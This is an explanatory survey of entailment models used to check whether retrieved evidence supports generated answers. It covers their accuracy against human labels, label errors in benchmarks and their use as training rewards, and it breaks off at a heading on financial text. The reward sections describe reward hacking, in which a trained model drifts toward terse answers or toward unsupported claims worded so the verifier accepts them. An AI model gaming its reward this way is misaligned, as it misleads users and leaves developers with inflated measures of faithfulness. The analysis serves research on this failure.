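# Entailment models as judges of factual support: accuracy, financial and numerical text, and use as training rewards

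## How an entailment model judges whether evidence supports an answer

An entailment model is a machine-learning model that takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the first supports the second. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). The first text is the *premise*, the second is the *hypothesis*, and the model assigns the pair one of three labels. For example, the premise "Revenue fell by a tenth in 2025" implies that revenue was lower in 2025 than in 2024 (*entailment*), rules out the hypothesis that revenue grew (*contradiction*), and leaves open whether the company made a loss (*neutral*).

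Much of the current interest in entailment models comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for a question and a language model writes the answer from them. The answer may still contain statements that the documents do not support. An entailment model can check for these by treating the documents as premises and the statements in the answer as hypotheses. A model used this way is called a *verifier*. Developers use verifiers to grade finished answers, to choose among drafts and, increasingly, to supply the reward when training a language model to keep to its evidence.

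### From a test of understanding to a test of facts

NLI labels rest on ordinary judgement rather than formal logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person who read the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large dataset built on this definition, with 570,152 labelled pairs. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true example, puppies running to catch a stick as the possible one and pets sitting on a couch as the false one.

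The photographs also mostly settled whether two captions referred to the same thing, because both were tied to one scene. This matters because "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. A verifier comparing two sentences about revenue has no shared scene to rely on, and the sentences may concern different companies or years.

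Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the exercise with 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls, but not company accounts. Both groups wanted a benchmark for how well a model represents the meaning of sentences, not for how well it checks facts.

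That use began with automatic summaries. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, started from the idea that a source article should entail everything in its summary. In one of their examples, a duchess is about to have her second child in the news story, but in the summary it is her young son, Prince George, who is about to give birth. Neutral was a harmless third label in the original datasets, but a summary statement that the article neither supports nor contradicts is an invention, and Falke and colleagues counted it as an error. A later survey, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic errors, which add what the source does not contain.

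The first results were poor. Falke and colleagues used a summariser to generate many candidate summaries for each of 100 news articles, then used an NLI model to pick the candidate with the highest entailment score. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Eleven summaries improved and fourteen got worse, a difference too small to establish harm, but there was clearly no gain. A stronger model did better on a separate validation sample, where it cut incorrect summaries from 42% to 28%. Even so, all five models they tried failed on an article about a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser, which had opened for inspection after his death. Every model gave a probability of entailment of 96% or more to a candidate sentence stating that the home "was built for inspection". The researchers suspected that the models relied on shared words and were affected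 by *domain shift*, a difference between the text a verifier is trained on and the text it must judge.

### The pipeline, step by step

Current systems follow much the same sequence that Falke and colleagues used, with retrieval added at the front.

A search component first ranks passages by relevance and keeps a few. The medical system in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) keeps five. The verdict is based only on these passages, so it is unreliable if the search returns the wrong documents. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) reviewed 250 of their fact-checking system's errors by hand and found that retrieval failures were the main cause, especially evidence about the wrong person or thing.

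The system then splits the answer into *claims* to check. A claim may be a whole sentence, or a language model may break each sentence into smaller statements. The verifier receives every claim paired with every passage, with the passage as premise and the claim as hypothesis. For each pair, it returns three probabilities that add up to one. The number of pairs grows quickly. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small verifiers that are inexpensive to run, a biography of 110 to 150 words breaks into 26 to 41 facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 verdicts.

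What remains is to turn a grid of probabilities into one score. Falke and colleagues take, for each sentence, the highest entailment probability that any piece of the source gives it, since one supporting passage is enough. They then average over the sentences, since all of them need support. For an answer with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and passages $p_1, \dots, p_m$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le i\le m} P(\text{entailment}\mid p_i, s_j)$$

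Suppose a user asks how a food company did in 2025. The search returns three passages. Passage A gives revenue of $412 million in 2025 against $388 million in 2024. Passage B attributes most of the increase to frozen food. Passage C states that the company expects further growth in 2026. The language model answers in three sentences: revenue rose to $412 million, frozen food drove the growth, and management expects the same rate of growth next year. The verifier might return these entailment probabilities:

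| | Revenue rose to $412 million | Frozen food drove the growth | Same growth rate expected next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Passage B | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Passage C | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Best support | **0.94** | **0.71** | **0.38** |

The mean of the best scores is 0.68. Two of the three sentences pass a threshold of 0.5, so the answer's *faithfulness* is two thirds (Ji and colleagues call this share the support rate). A system that compares the mean with 0.5 accepts the whole answer, but one that requires every claim to pass rejects it, because passage C predicts growth but doesn't give the rate.

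Averaging the claim scores can hide an invented sentence among well-supported ones. Requiring every claim to be supported prevents this, but a single wrong verdict is then enough to reject a sound answer. Using *WiCE*, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences paired with the web pages they cite, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that taking the lowest claim score was too sensitive to mistakes by the verifier or by the step that splits sentences into claims. They used the harmonic mean instead, which gives low scores more influence than an ordinary average does. For the answer above, the harmonic mean is 0.59.

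Thresholds also vary. *MiniCheck* uses 0.5 throughout and reports that the exact value matters little, because most verifiers give scores close to 0 or 1. Dixit and Pandey use 0.60. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a study of summary checking, uses labelled examples to pick a separate threshold for each dataset. A lower threshold accepts more unsupported claims (*false acceptances*) but rejects fewer well-supported ones.

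### Three designs of verifier

The pipeline needs a probability or at least a label for each pair, and developers obtain it in three main ways.

A *trained classifier* reads the premise and hypothesis together. Its last layer, the classification head, produces one number per label, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities. Training on labelled pairs adjusts the head and the layers beneath it to this one task. Ji and colleagues use a small biomedical language model trained on clinical sentence pairs. The best checker in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters and only two outputs, supported and unsupported, because contradictions were rare in the data it had to judge. Such models are cheap to run. Checking 13,000 test claims with this one cost 24 cents, against $107 for GPT-4 at the prices of the time. Their output includes no explanation, so a low score on a long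 sentence does not show which part is wrong.

The second design does not use the head and instead scores labels by their *log-probability*. The developer gives a general language model a prompt that contains the evidence and the claim and stops where the label should come. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the system takes the log-probabilities of the label words. If these are −1.6 for "entailment", −0.7 for "neutral" and −2.3 for "contradiction", then exponentiating and rescaling them gives 0.25, 0.62 and 0.13. These numbers depend both on the evidence and on the model's general tendency to produce one label word rather than another. That tendency can outweigh the evidence. In the medical training runs of Ji and colleagues, for example, a verifier of this kind labelled more than 97% of claims neutral.

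An *LLM judge* is a general language model that writes its verdict in response to instructions. It needs no special training data and can do several steps at once. For example, Ji and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini split the answer into claims and judge them all in a single call. The instructions affect the results, and the ones Ji and colleagues used discouraged neutral verdicts. If a judge returns only a label, there is no score to apply a threshold to. A developer who rents the judge from another company also pays for every call, which adds up over the many thousands of answers in a training run.

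### Long evidence, compound claims and scattered support

All three designs can struggle with long evidence because NLI models were developed on short texts. Premises average 14 words in the 2015 dataset and 22 in its successor, while the web pages in *WiCE* average about 120 sentences. Laban and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a document that was short but still far longer than any premise in the training data. They paired it with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. When the NLI model compared the whole document with the whole summary, it gave an entailment score of 0.91. When it compared them sentence by sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the lowest going to the unsupported sentence.

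Splitting the evidence into pieces is therefore standard, but there is no agreed size for them. Laban and colleagues got their best results with one or two sentences at a time. Kamoi and colleagues did better with chunks of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) than with single sentences, which often make no sense without their neighbours. Their better models had been trained on paragraph-length premises, so the right size probably depends on the verifier. Software can also introduce a cruder error by cutting off long passages. In the default settings of Ji and colleagues' system, a 256-token limit left only one or two sentences of retrieved text. The verifier may then correctly label the text it received as neutral, even though the full document supports or contradicts the answer.

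More passages also mean more chances for a false acceptance, because the formula keeps only the highest score. If a verifier wrongly accepted an unsupported claim on 2% of passages, and these mistakes were independent, it would accept the claim on at least one of 50 passages 64% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but Laban and colleagues found that the maximum is sensitive to outliers. Their improved version sorts all the scores for a sentence into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin.

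Compound claims cause a different kind of error. *MiniCheck* discusses a summary of a broadcast interview, which says some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The sentence makes four claims, and only one is false: the expert in the transcript disagrees about labour but concedes the point about weather. Partly supported sentences are common. In the development set of *WiCE*, the cited pages supported 33% of Wikipedia sentences fully, 55% in part and 12% not at all. None of the three NLI labels covers partial support, and a verifier that finds support for most of a sentence may well give the whole sentence a high score.

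The obvious remedy is to split the sentence into smaller claims before checking it. Kamoi and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and found that the smaller claims covered everything in the original for 92% of sentences. Most of the verifiers they tried were more accurate after splitting. *MiniCheck* reports no consistent gain, with two to four times as much computation. The results may differ partly because the verifiers in *MiniCheck* had been trained on sentences with several facts, and splitting should help most when a verifier can't handle such sentences on its own.

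Splitting can also strip a claim of the context that gives it meaning. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) describe a chatbot that is asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and replies that "he was 25 years old". On its own, the reply has no definite meaning, so no passage can support it. A person or program must first rewrite it to include Harrison's name and the album.

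The same reply shows what happens when support is scattered across passages. Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968. If one passage gives the birth date and another the release date, neither alone entails his age at the time. Both scores will be low, so the highest will be too, and the claim fails even though the passages together fully support it. Falke and colleagues' formula assumes that one source sentence is enough, and *MiniCheck* assumes that one document is. In *WiCE*, claims with full or partial support drew on 3.1 sentences on average. The same problem arises for a growth rate in a financial answer when this year's revenue and last year's are in different passages.

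There are partial remedies. A system can join several passages into one premise, but this brings back the problem of length. Dixit and Pandey add the average of the six highest entailment scores to their formula to credit broad support. But each score still comes from a passage read alone, so the term favours claims that several passages repeat and does little for claims that only several passages together establish. *MiniCheck* instead trains the verifier on documents in which two sentences support a fact only in combination. A matching set of documents leaves out one of the two, so a model trained on both sets has to look for both sentences.

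### Supported is not the same as true

Even a perfect verifier would judge only whether a source supports a statement. Rashkin and colleagues define support by asking whether a typical reader, given a source P and a statement s, would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately leave aside whether s is true, and treat source quality as a separate measurement.

Evidence can support a false claim and fail to support a true one. A summariser may add correct background that is missing from the article. Laban and colleagues call such a summary accurate but inconsistent, and their method gives it a lower score. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the Wikipedia sentences in their dataset that lack support in the cited page are still true. A claim can also match its source exactly and be false because the source is wrong or out of date. If the food company later restated its 2025 revenue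 as $405 million, the original report would still fully support an answer of $412 million.

If the search returns both reports, the formula makes the problem worse, because the maximum keeps the passage that agrees and discards the one that contradicts. A penalty for contradiction may not fix this. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores answers with the same mean of maxima and gives contradiction a large negative weight, but it applies the weight to each passage before taking the maximum, so one supporting passage still cancels any number of contradicting ones. Dixit and Pandey record the strongest contradiction separately and subtract a penalty when it exceeds the strongest support, so their score at least reflects some conflicts between sources.

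Support also says nothing about relevance. A sentence copied from a retrieved passage has excellent support whether or not it answers the question.

### From score to training reward

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) distinguishes between using a verifier to pick the best of several sampled answers and using it to provide the reward in training. A verifier that only picks among samples can at worst promote a bad answer that was already there. When its scores are used as the training reward, they change which answers the model produces.

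Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model, called the *policy*, so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The *reward* is a number given to each answer. To compute it, Ji and colleagues score each entailed claim as +1, each neutral claim as 0 and each contradicted claim as −1.5. They multiply each score by the verifier's confidence, average the results, and use that average to raise or lower a separate score for correctness.

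Many of the experiments on verifier rewards use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's *advantage* measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

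Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences in reward within a group matter, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. *AgentV-RL* (2026), which trains a verifier by this method, discards such groups. A verifier that labels nearly everything neutral will very often give every answer in a group the same reward.

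Suppose the mean support score is the whole reward in the food company example, and the policy writes four answers. The three-sentence answer from before gets a reward of 0.68, a version without the doubtful third sentence gets 0.83, the first sentence alone gets 0.94, and a mostly invented answer gets 0.35. The group's mean is 0.70 and its standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are about −0.1, 0.6, 1.1 and −1.6, respectively. Training discourages invention, as intended, but it most strongly encourages the one-sentence answer, which tells the user the least.

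*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and needs no numerical reward during training. In Dixit and Pandey's version, the chosen answer has the correct verdict and a short justification from the evidence, while the rejected one has a wrong verdict or citations that do not fit. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model from before training, the method minimises

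$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. A developer can also let a verifier form the pairs, by taking a high-scoring answer as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. The verifier's mistakes then enter the training data as preferences.

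The frozen copy has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and training maximises the reward minus a multiple of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, where its answers are still fluent and varied, but limits how far it can move to increase reward.

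The penalty exists partly to limit *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The one-sentence answer about the food company is a mild case. A worse case would be a policy that learns to write unsupported sentences that the verifier wrongly accepts. Ji and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits the size of training steps but not their direction, so a policy with a flawed reward may reach the same shortcut more slowly. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of human-labelled claims does not measure this risk directly, because nobody wrote those claims to get a high score from it.

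## Accuracy on general text measured against human labels

Researchers measure a verifier's accuracy by asking people to label pairs of evidence and claim, then comparing the verifier's verdicts with those labels. Most studies reduce the labels to two, supported and unsupported. A claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports all of it, so contradicted, neutral and partly supported claims all count as unsupported.

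Plain accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In one widely used set of news summaries, only 10% of the claims are unsupported, so a program that passes everything would be right 90% of the time. Many studies therefore report *balanced accuracy*, which gives both labels equal weight:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims passed}}{\text{all supported claims}}+\frac{\text{unsupported claims flagged}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

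By this measure, the program that passes everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold that turns scores into verdicts, but the *area under the curve* (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A verifier with a high AUC can still give poor verdicts if its threshold is poorly chosen.

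### The first broad comparison

Early studies mostly tested methods on a single task, and many measured only whether a method ranked whole summarisation systems in the same order as people did. Such rankings are little help to a developer who needs to know whether the verdict on a particular sentence is right. *TRUE* (2022) combined 11 datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and claims about Wikipedia, converted their labels to binary form, and compared 12 methods by AUC.

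The three best methods were an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, with an average AUC of 81.5, the sentence-by-sentence method of Laban and colleagues (81.4), and a method that generates questions from the text being judged and checks whether the source gives the same answers (80.7). The next best averaged 72.2. Combining the scores of the top three raised the average to 86.0, so they were making somewhat different mistakes. A smaller version of the NLI model scored 4.7 points lower. AUC fell for all three methods when the source was longer than 200 tokens.

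They also missed small distortions. All three methods accepted a chatbot's claim that "philately" is "actually a french word", although according to the source it is the English version of a French word.

### Training data made for checking facts

The NLI model in *TRUE* was trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of examples that people wrote to get existing models to misclassify them. *MiniCheck* argues that such data doesn't resemble a verifier's task of checking sentences that contain several facts against evidence spread over a document. Labelling real errors of this kind is expensive, so *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to create training examples in two ways.

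The first method produces MiniCheck's matched documents, which either contain both of the sentences needed to establish a fact or leave one out. GPT-3.5 splits an existing claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 writes the sentences and the documents. The researchers discarded the 53% of documents with a sentence left out that still supported the claim. They also recombined the facts into shorter claims. The same claim therefore appears in the training data with passages that support it and passages that don't, so a model can't learn to label it without reading the passage.

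The second method starts with real news articles, which are more like the documents a verifier checks in practice. The researchers divide an article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in a sentence. They then delete one sentence of the article at a time and have GPT-4 check which facts in the summary are still supported. They also pair each summary sentence with the other two parts of the article, which may support some of it.

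The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI. Three of the researchers checked 80 synthetic examples and agreed on a correct label for each. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels in about 80% of cases, while the three researchers' initial labels matched them in 85% to 88%.

The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 13,000 test claims, most written by language models, from ten human-labelled datasets. It excludes datasets with deliberately inserted errors, because such errors differ from those that models make. The 770-million-parameter *MiniCheck* model averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 70.4% for the best earlier specialised verifier and 75.3% for GPT-4. Without the synthetic examples in its training data, it scored 59.9%. Training on more NLI data instead helped little, since a model of the same size trained on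 all 163,000 ANLI examples reached only 61.4%.

Scores have risen little since then. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-MiniCheck* reports 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter successor. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks that model above much larger ones and attributes its performance to how its makers selected its training data. Director-AI, a software project built around a small verifier called FactCG, has published scores for some newer LLM judges.

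| Verifier | Type | Balanced accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Trained verifier | 77.4% | Bespoke Labs |
| FactCG | Trained verifier | 75.9% | Director-AI |
| GPT-4 (early 2024) | LLM judge | 75.3% | *MiniCheck* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | LLM judge | 75.1% | Director-AI |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | Trained verifier | 74.7% | *MiniCheck* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LLM judge | 74.3% | Director-AI |
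| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 73.5% | Director-AI |

Differences of a point or two in this table mean little. Director-AI has a stake in the comparison, and its figure for FactCG is 1.4 points below the one in FactCG's own paper, which it attributes to different thresholds and versions of the data. None of the LLM judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, but it is still odd that Claude Sonnet 4.6 does no better than the GPT-4 of early 2024, a far less capable model. The labels may be limiting the scores. On ExpertQA, a part of the benchmark with questions from specialists in 32 fields, GPT-4 and MiniCheck both score 59%, not far above chance.

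### Wrong and ambiguous labels

*TRUE* had already found a sign of this problem. It re-examined 80 examples that all three leading methods had got wrong and judged the human label to be mistaken in 35 of them, compared with only 10 in a random sample of 100. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, searched for such errors systematically and measured how much they affect the ranking of verifiers.

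They drew on 14 benchmarks, 11 of them from a later version of LLM-AggreFact. A language model first removed about 42% of the items because nobody could check them in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". The researchers also dropped statements copied almost word for word from the document. Balancing the two labels and removing duplicates left 1,749 items.

Four large language models then judged every item and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three LLM judges examined the reasoning in these cases. One checked whether it covered the whole statement, another whether it led to the verdict, and the third whether each step was sound. People reviewed only the 344 items whose reasoning passed all three checks. Two of the paper's authors read each item, which took about four minutes, and they initially agreed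 on only 52%. They then reviewed many of the disagreements to separate their own mistakes from real ambiguity.

They concluded that the human label was wrong for 117 items, that 159 items were ambiguous, and that the language models were wrong on the remaining 68. The most common ambiguities came from incomplete context (38%) and vague wording (30%). Others depended on outside knowledge, such as whether a reader should know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club, or on rounding, such as whether 1,000 matches 1,000.3.

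Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items to make a new benchmark, ClearFacts, with 1,590 items. The corrections often changed a label from unsupported to supported, so verifiers had been marked wrong for accepting claims that their sources supported. In the news-summary set mentioned earlier, the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21 and the number of supported ones rose from 47 to 62. In ExpertQA, unsupported items fell from 50 to 29.

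The ranking changed too. The scores are macro F1, the average of two per-label scores that each account for missed cases and false alarms. MiniCheck-7B rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers because other models gained more. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and moved from third to second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first both times.

This procedure probably exaggerates MiniCheck's fall somewhat. It could find a label error only if at least one of the four language models disagreed with the label, so any mistakes all four shared with the human annotators stayed in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking but kept closely related models, including o1 and a newer Llama model. On the ambiguous items alone, with their original labels, MiniCheck scored 30.9 and o1 scored 9.4, partly because the items were chosen from those where language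 models had disagreed with the label. Still, people confirmed every correction, and the original ranking of MiniCheck above o1 is hard to defend. Seo and colleagues also warn that the combined 16% of wrong and ambiguous items does not apply to the full benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data first.

### Claims that need several steps

The comparison so far used prompts without worked examples. When Seo and colleagues added nine examples to the prompt, 12 of their 13 verifiers improved, and o1 scored highest, at 88.7. The GPT-4 score in the earlier table also came from a prompt without examples, so it may understate how well an LLM judge could perform.

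Small verifiers lag furthest behind on claims that need several steps of reasoning. Two of the 14 benchmarks concentrate on these. Hover has claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench includes structured data and financial tables. The macro F1 scores on ClearFacts, by origin of the item, were:

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact (scientific claims) | CoverBench | Hover |
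|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| The same model with added multi-step data (ClearCheck) | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

MiniCheck is within four points of o1 on the first two groups but trails o1 by 16 points on CoverBench and 10 on Hover. An average made up mostly of simpler claims would hide most of this gap.

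The researchers built ClearCheck, in the last row, to narrow this gap. A language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, asks a question about it, and answers the question from another article. For instance, the fact "computers can execute programs" prompts the question "What is a program?" Repeating this gives a chain of facts from different documents, which the model combines into one statement. To make unsupported examples, the researchers remove some of the documents or change a detail. Adding 25,200 examples made this way to the training data raised the score on CoverBench by 7.5 points and on Hover by 5.4, while scores on the simpler claims hardly changed. Part of the weakness of small verifiers therefore comes from their training data, although ClearCheck is still nine points behind o1 on CoverBench.

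### Whether verdicts depend on the evidence

A verifier can also reach the right answer through a shortcut, such as accepting a claim because it shares many words with the source. Falke and colleagues suspected early NLI models of doing this. One of the 12 methods compared in *TRUE* only counts shared words, so its scores show how well the shortcut works. On BEGIN, a dataset of chatbot replies, the word count had an AUC of 86.4, compared with 82.6 for the large NLI model. Supported replies in BEGIN share many more words with their sources than unsupported ones do, so a good score there is weak evidence that a verifier does more than match words.

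PAWS better tests whether a model does more than match words, because its sentence pairs share nearly all their words whether or not they agree. One sentence describes Tommy Lee producing some tracks with Michael Beinhorn on drums, and its partner swaps the two names. On PAWS, the word count scored 51.1, which is about chance, while the NLI model scored 86.4 and FactCC, an older verifier for summaries, scored 64.0. Large NLI models can evidently do more than match words, but these scores don't rule out that they rely on matching when a sentence is long or unfamiliar.

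Another shortcut is to ignore the evidence and rely on knowledge from training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, using LLM verifiers that label a claim and cite the sentences that justify the label. The researchers deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. A verifier that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are gone.

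On FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.1-8B started with an accuracy of 83% and kept 56% of that accuracy after the first round of deleting cited sentences. GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its initial accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER raised the Llama model's initial accuracy to 96%, but the model kept 89% of that accuracy after both the first and fourth rounds. The fine-tuned model was excellent by the usual measure, but its verdicts hardly changed when the evidence was removed.

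Factors other than memory could also explain this result. The researchers had excluded claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never rewarded the model for using that label. Some documents may also still contain supporting sentences after a deletion. Even so, the verifier passes claims with or without the evidence it cites, which would concern anyone who relies on it.

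As a remedy, Deng and colleagues propose a training method called REAL, which shows the model each claim twice, first with the full document and the correct label, then with the supporting sentences removed and "not enough information" as the answer. Three other language models help to find supporting sentences that the original annotators had not marked. After this training, initial accuracy on FEVER was still 96%, and less than 1% of it remained after the first deletion. REAL reduced initial accuracy more on claims about climate change, where it was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues did not test small entailment classifiers. MiniCheck's training data includes documents with missing sentences, which should encourage the same dependence on evidence, but a high score on LLM-AggreFact does not establish that dependence.

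*Can We Trust the Judges* (2026) instead keeps the evidence fixed and makes the answers worse. For each of 100 question-answer pairs, the researchers created four increasingly inaccurate versions of the answer and checked whether the scores fell as accuracy did. On a scale where −1 means the scores tracked the decline perfectly, a method that combines a language model with NLI scored −0.96 and an LLM judge scored −0.79. The comparison is not fair because the judge used a smaller language model, but the paper reports that LLM judges were generally weaker at this task than the alternatives.

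### Thresholds and other settings

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, argue that needing a separate threshold for each dataset is a basic practical weakness of entailment classifiers. A developer with a new kind of document has no labelled examples for choosing that threshold.

*MiniCheck* shows that verifiers differ greatly in how much they depend on a tuned threshold. A version of the summary checker by Laban and colleagues scored 62.1% on LLM-AggreFact with a fixed threshold and 71.3% with one tuned for each dataset. MiniCheck's own model improved only from 74.7% to 75.1%. A version of that model trained without synthetic data scored 59.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and 69.1% after tuning. More than half of the benefit of the synthetic data therefore came from moving scores to the right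 side of 0.5, and the rest came from better separating supported claims from unsupported ones.

Ye and colleagues avoid the threshold by having a language model answer "true" or "false". Their prompt is based on advice for reading tests. The model first checks whether the document mentions the people or things in the claim, then whether the document supports their descriptions and the relation between them, and finally whether the rest of the claim can be inferred. This method used over 80% fewer tokens than unguided reasoning and set a new best result on one of two benchmarks. Its strictness depends on the wording of the prompt, as with any LLM judge.

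Another solution is to label examples from the new source. *RAGScope* (2026) found that well-calibrated scores could invert when the evidence came from a different source, and that 50 to 200 labels from that source were enough to restore a useful ranking. Performance also depends on the type of task. In *MuninAI* (2026), MiniCheck had an AUC of 95.0 on question answering but only 70.8 and 72.3 on two other tasks from the same dataset, in a check of 120 answers. Moving to financial text, which the FinNLI benchmark covers, is an even larger change.

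Two verifiers can also find similar shares of claims supported while disagreeing on many individual claims. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) scored 9,226 claims with two small verifiers, which found 51.2% and 52.1% of them supported. They gave the same verdict on only 74.9% of the claims. The two are therefore not interchangeable despite their similar averages, and as training rewards they would often push a model in different directions.

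LLM judges vary at least as much. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with one person's labels on 10% of 492 summary sentences, and the worst disagreed on almost 29%. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two language models added unsupported claims at nearly the same rate according to one judge (0.25 and 0.26), but a stronger judge put the rates at 0.56 and 0.41. That was a small pilot study, and the difference between the models was barely statistically significant.

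### How common unsupported claims are

Even a well-tuned verifier can raise mostly false alarms if unsupported claims are rare. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. It catches 75% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 supported ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. It flags 75 + 90 = 165 claims, and fewer than half of them are unsupported. Of the 835 claims it passes, 25 are unsupported.

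The proportion of unsupported text depends heavily on which model wrote it. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives figures for RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages in answers to questions. They found at least one in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and in 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. If the same verifier judged 1,000 items at each of these rates, the results would be very different:

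| Unsupported items per 1,000 | Flagged | Real errors among the flagged | Passed | Unsupported among the passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 129 | 33 (26%) | 871 | 11 (1.3%) |
| 100 | 165 | 75 (45%) | 835 | 25 (3.0%) |
| 512 | 433 | 384 (89%) | 567 | 128 (23%) |

Balanced accuracy is 82.5% in every row. To know how far to trust a flag or a pass, a developer has to estimate how often the system's own answers lack support. The benchmarks don't provide that estimate, because the proportion of unsupported claims ranges from 10% to 77% across the LLM-AggreFact datasets.

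### Claims written to please the verifier

The table assumes that the verifier catches 75% of unsupported claims, whatever their source. This assumption is least reliable when the verifier is used as a training reward, because the 75% is an average over the errors in one benchmark, and training favours the errors that the verifier accepts.

For example, suppose a verifier catches every unsupported claim except those that reuse the source's wording while changing its meaning, which it always accepts. If a quarter of the unsupported claims in the benchmark are of this type, the verifier catches 75% of them overall. A policy trained against it gets full reward for this type of error but none for other types. If this type grows to 90% of the policy's unsupported claims, the verifier will catch only 10% of the policy's unsupported claims, while its benchmark score stays at 75%.

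A second verifier might also catch 75% but miss the rest at random, leaving no pattern for a policy to learn. It would be a much safer reward than the first, but the two would get the same score on the benchmark. Researchers have used MiniCheck as a reward. Measuring its accuracy in that role requires new human labels on the answers that the trained model writes.

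## Loss of accuracy on financial text, and what retraining recovers

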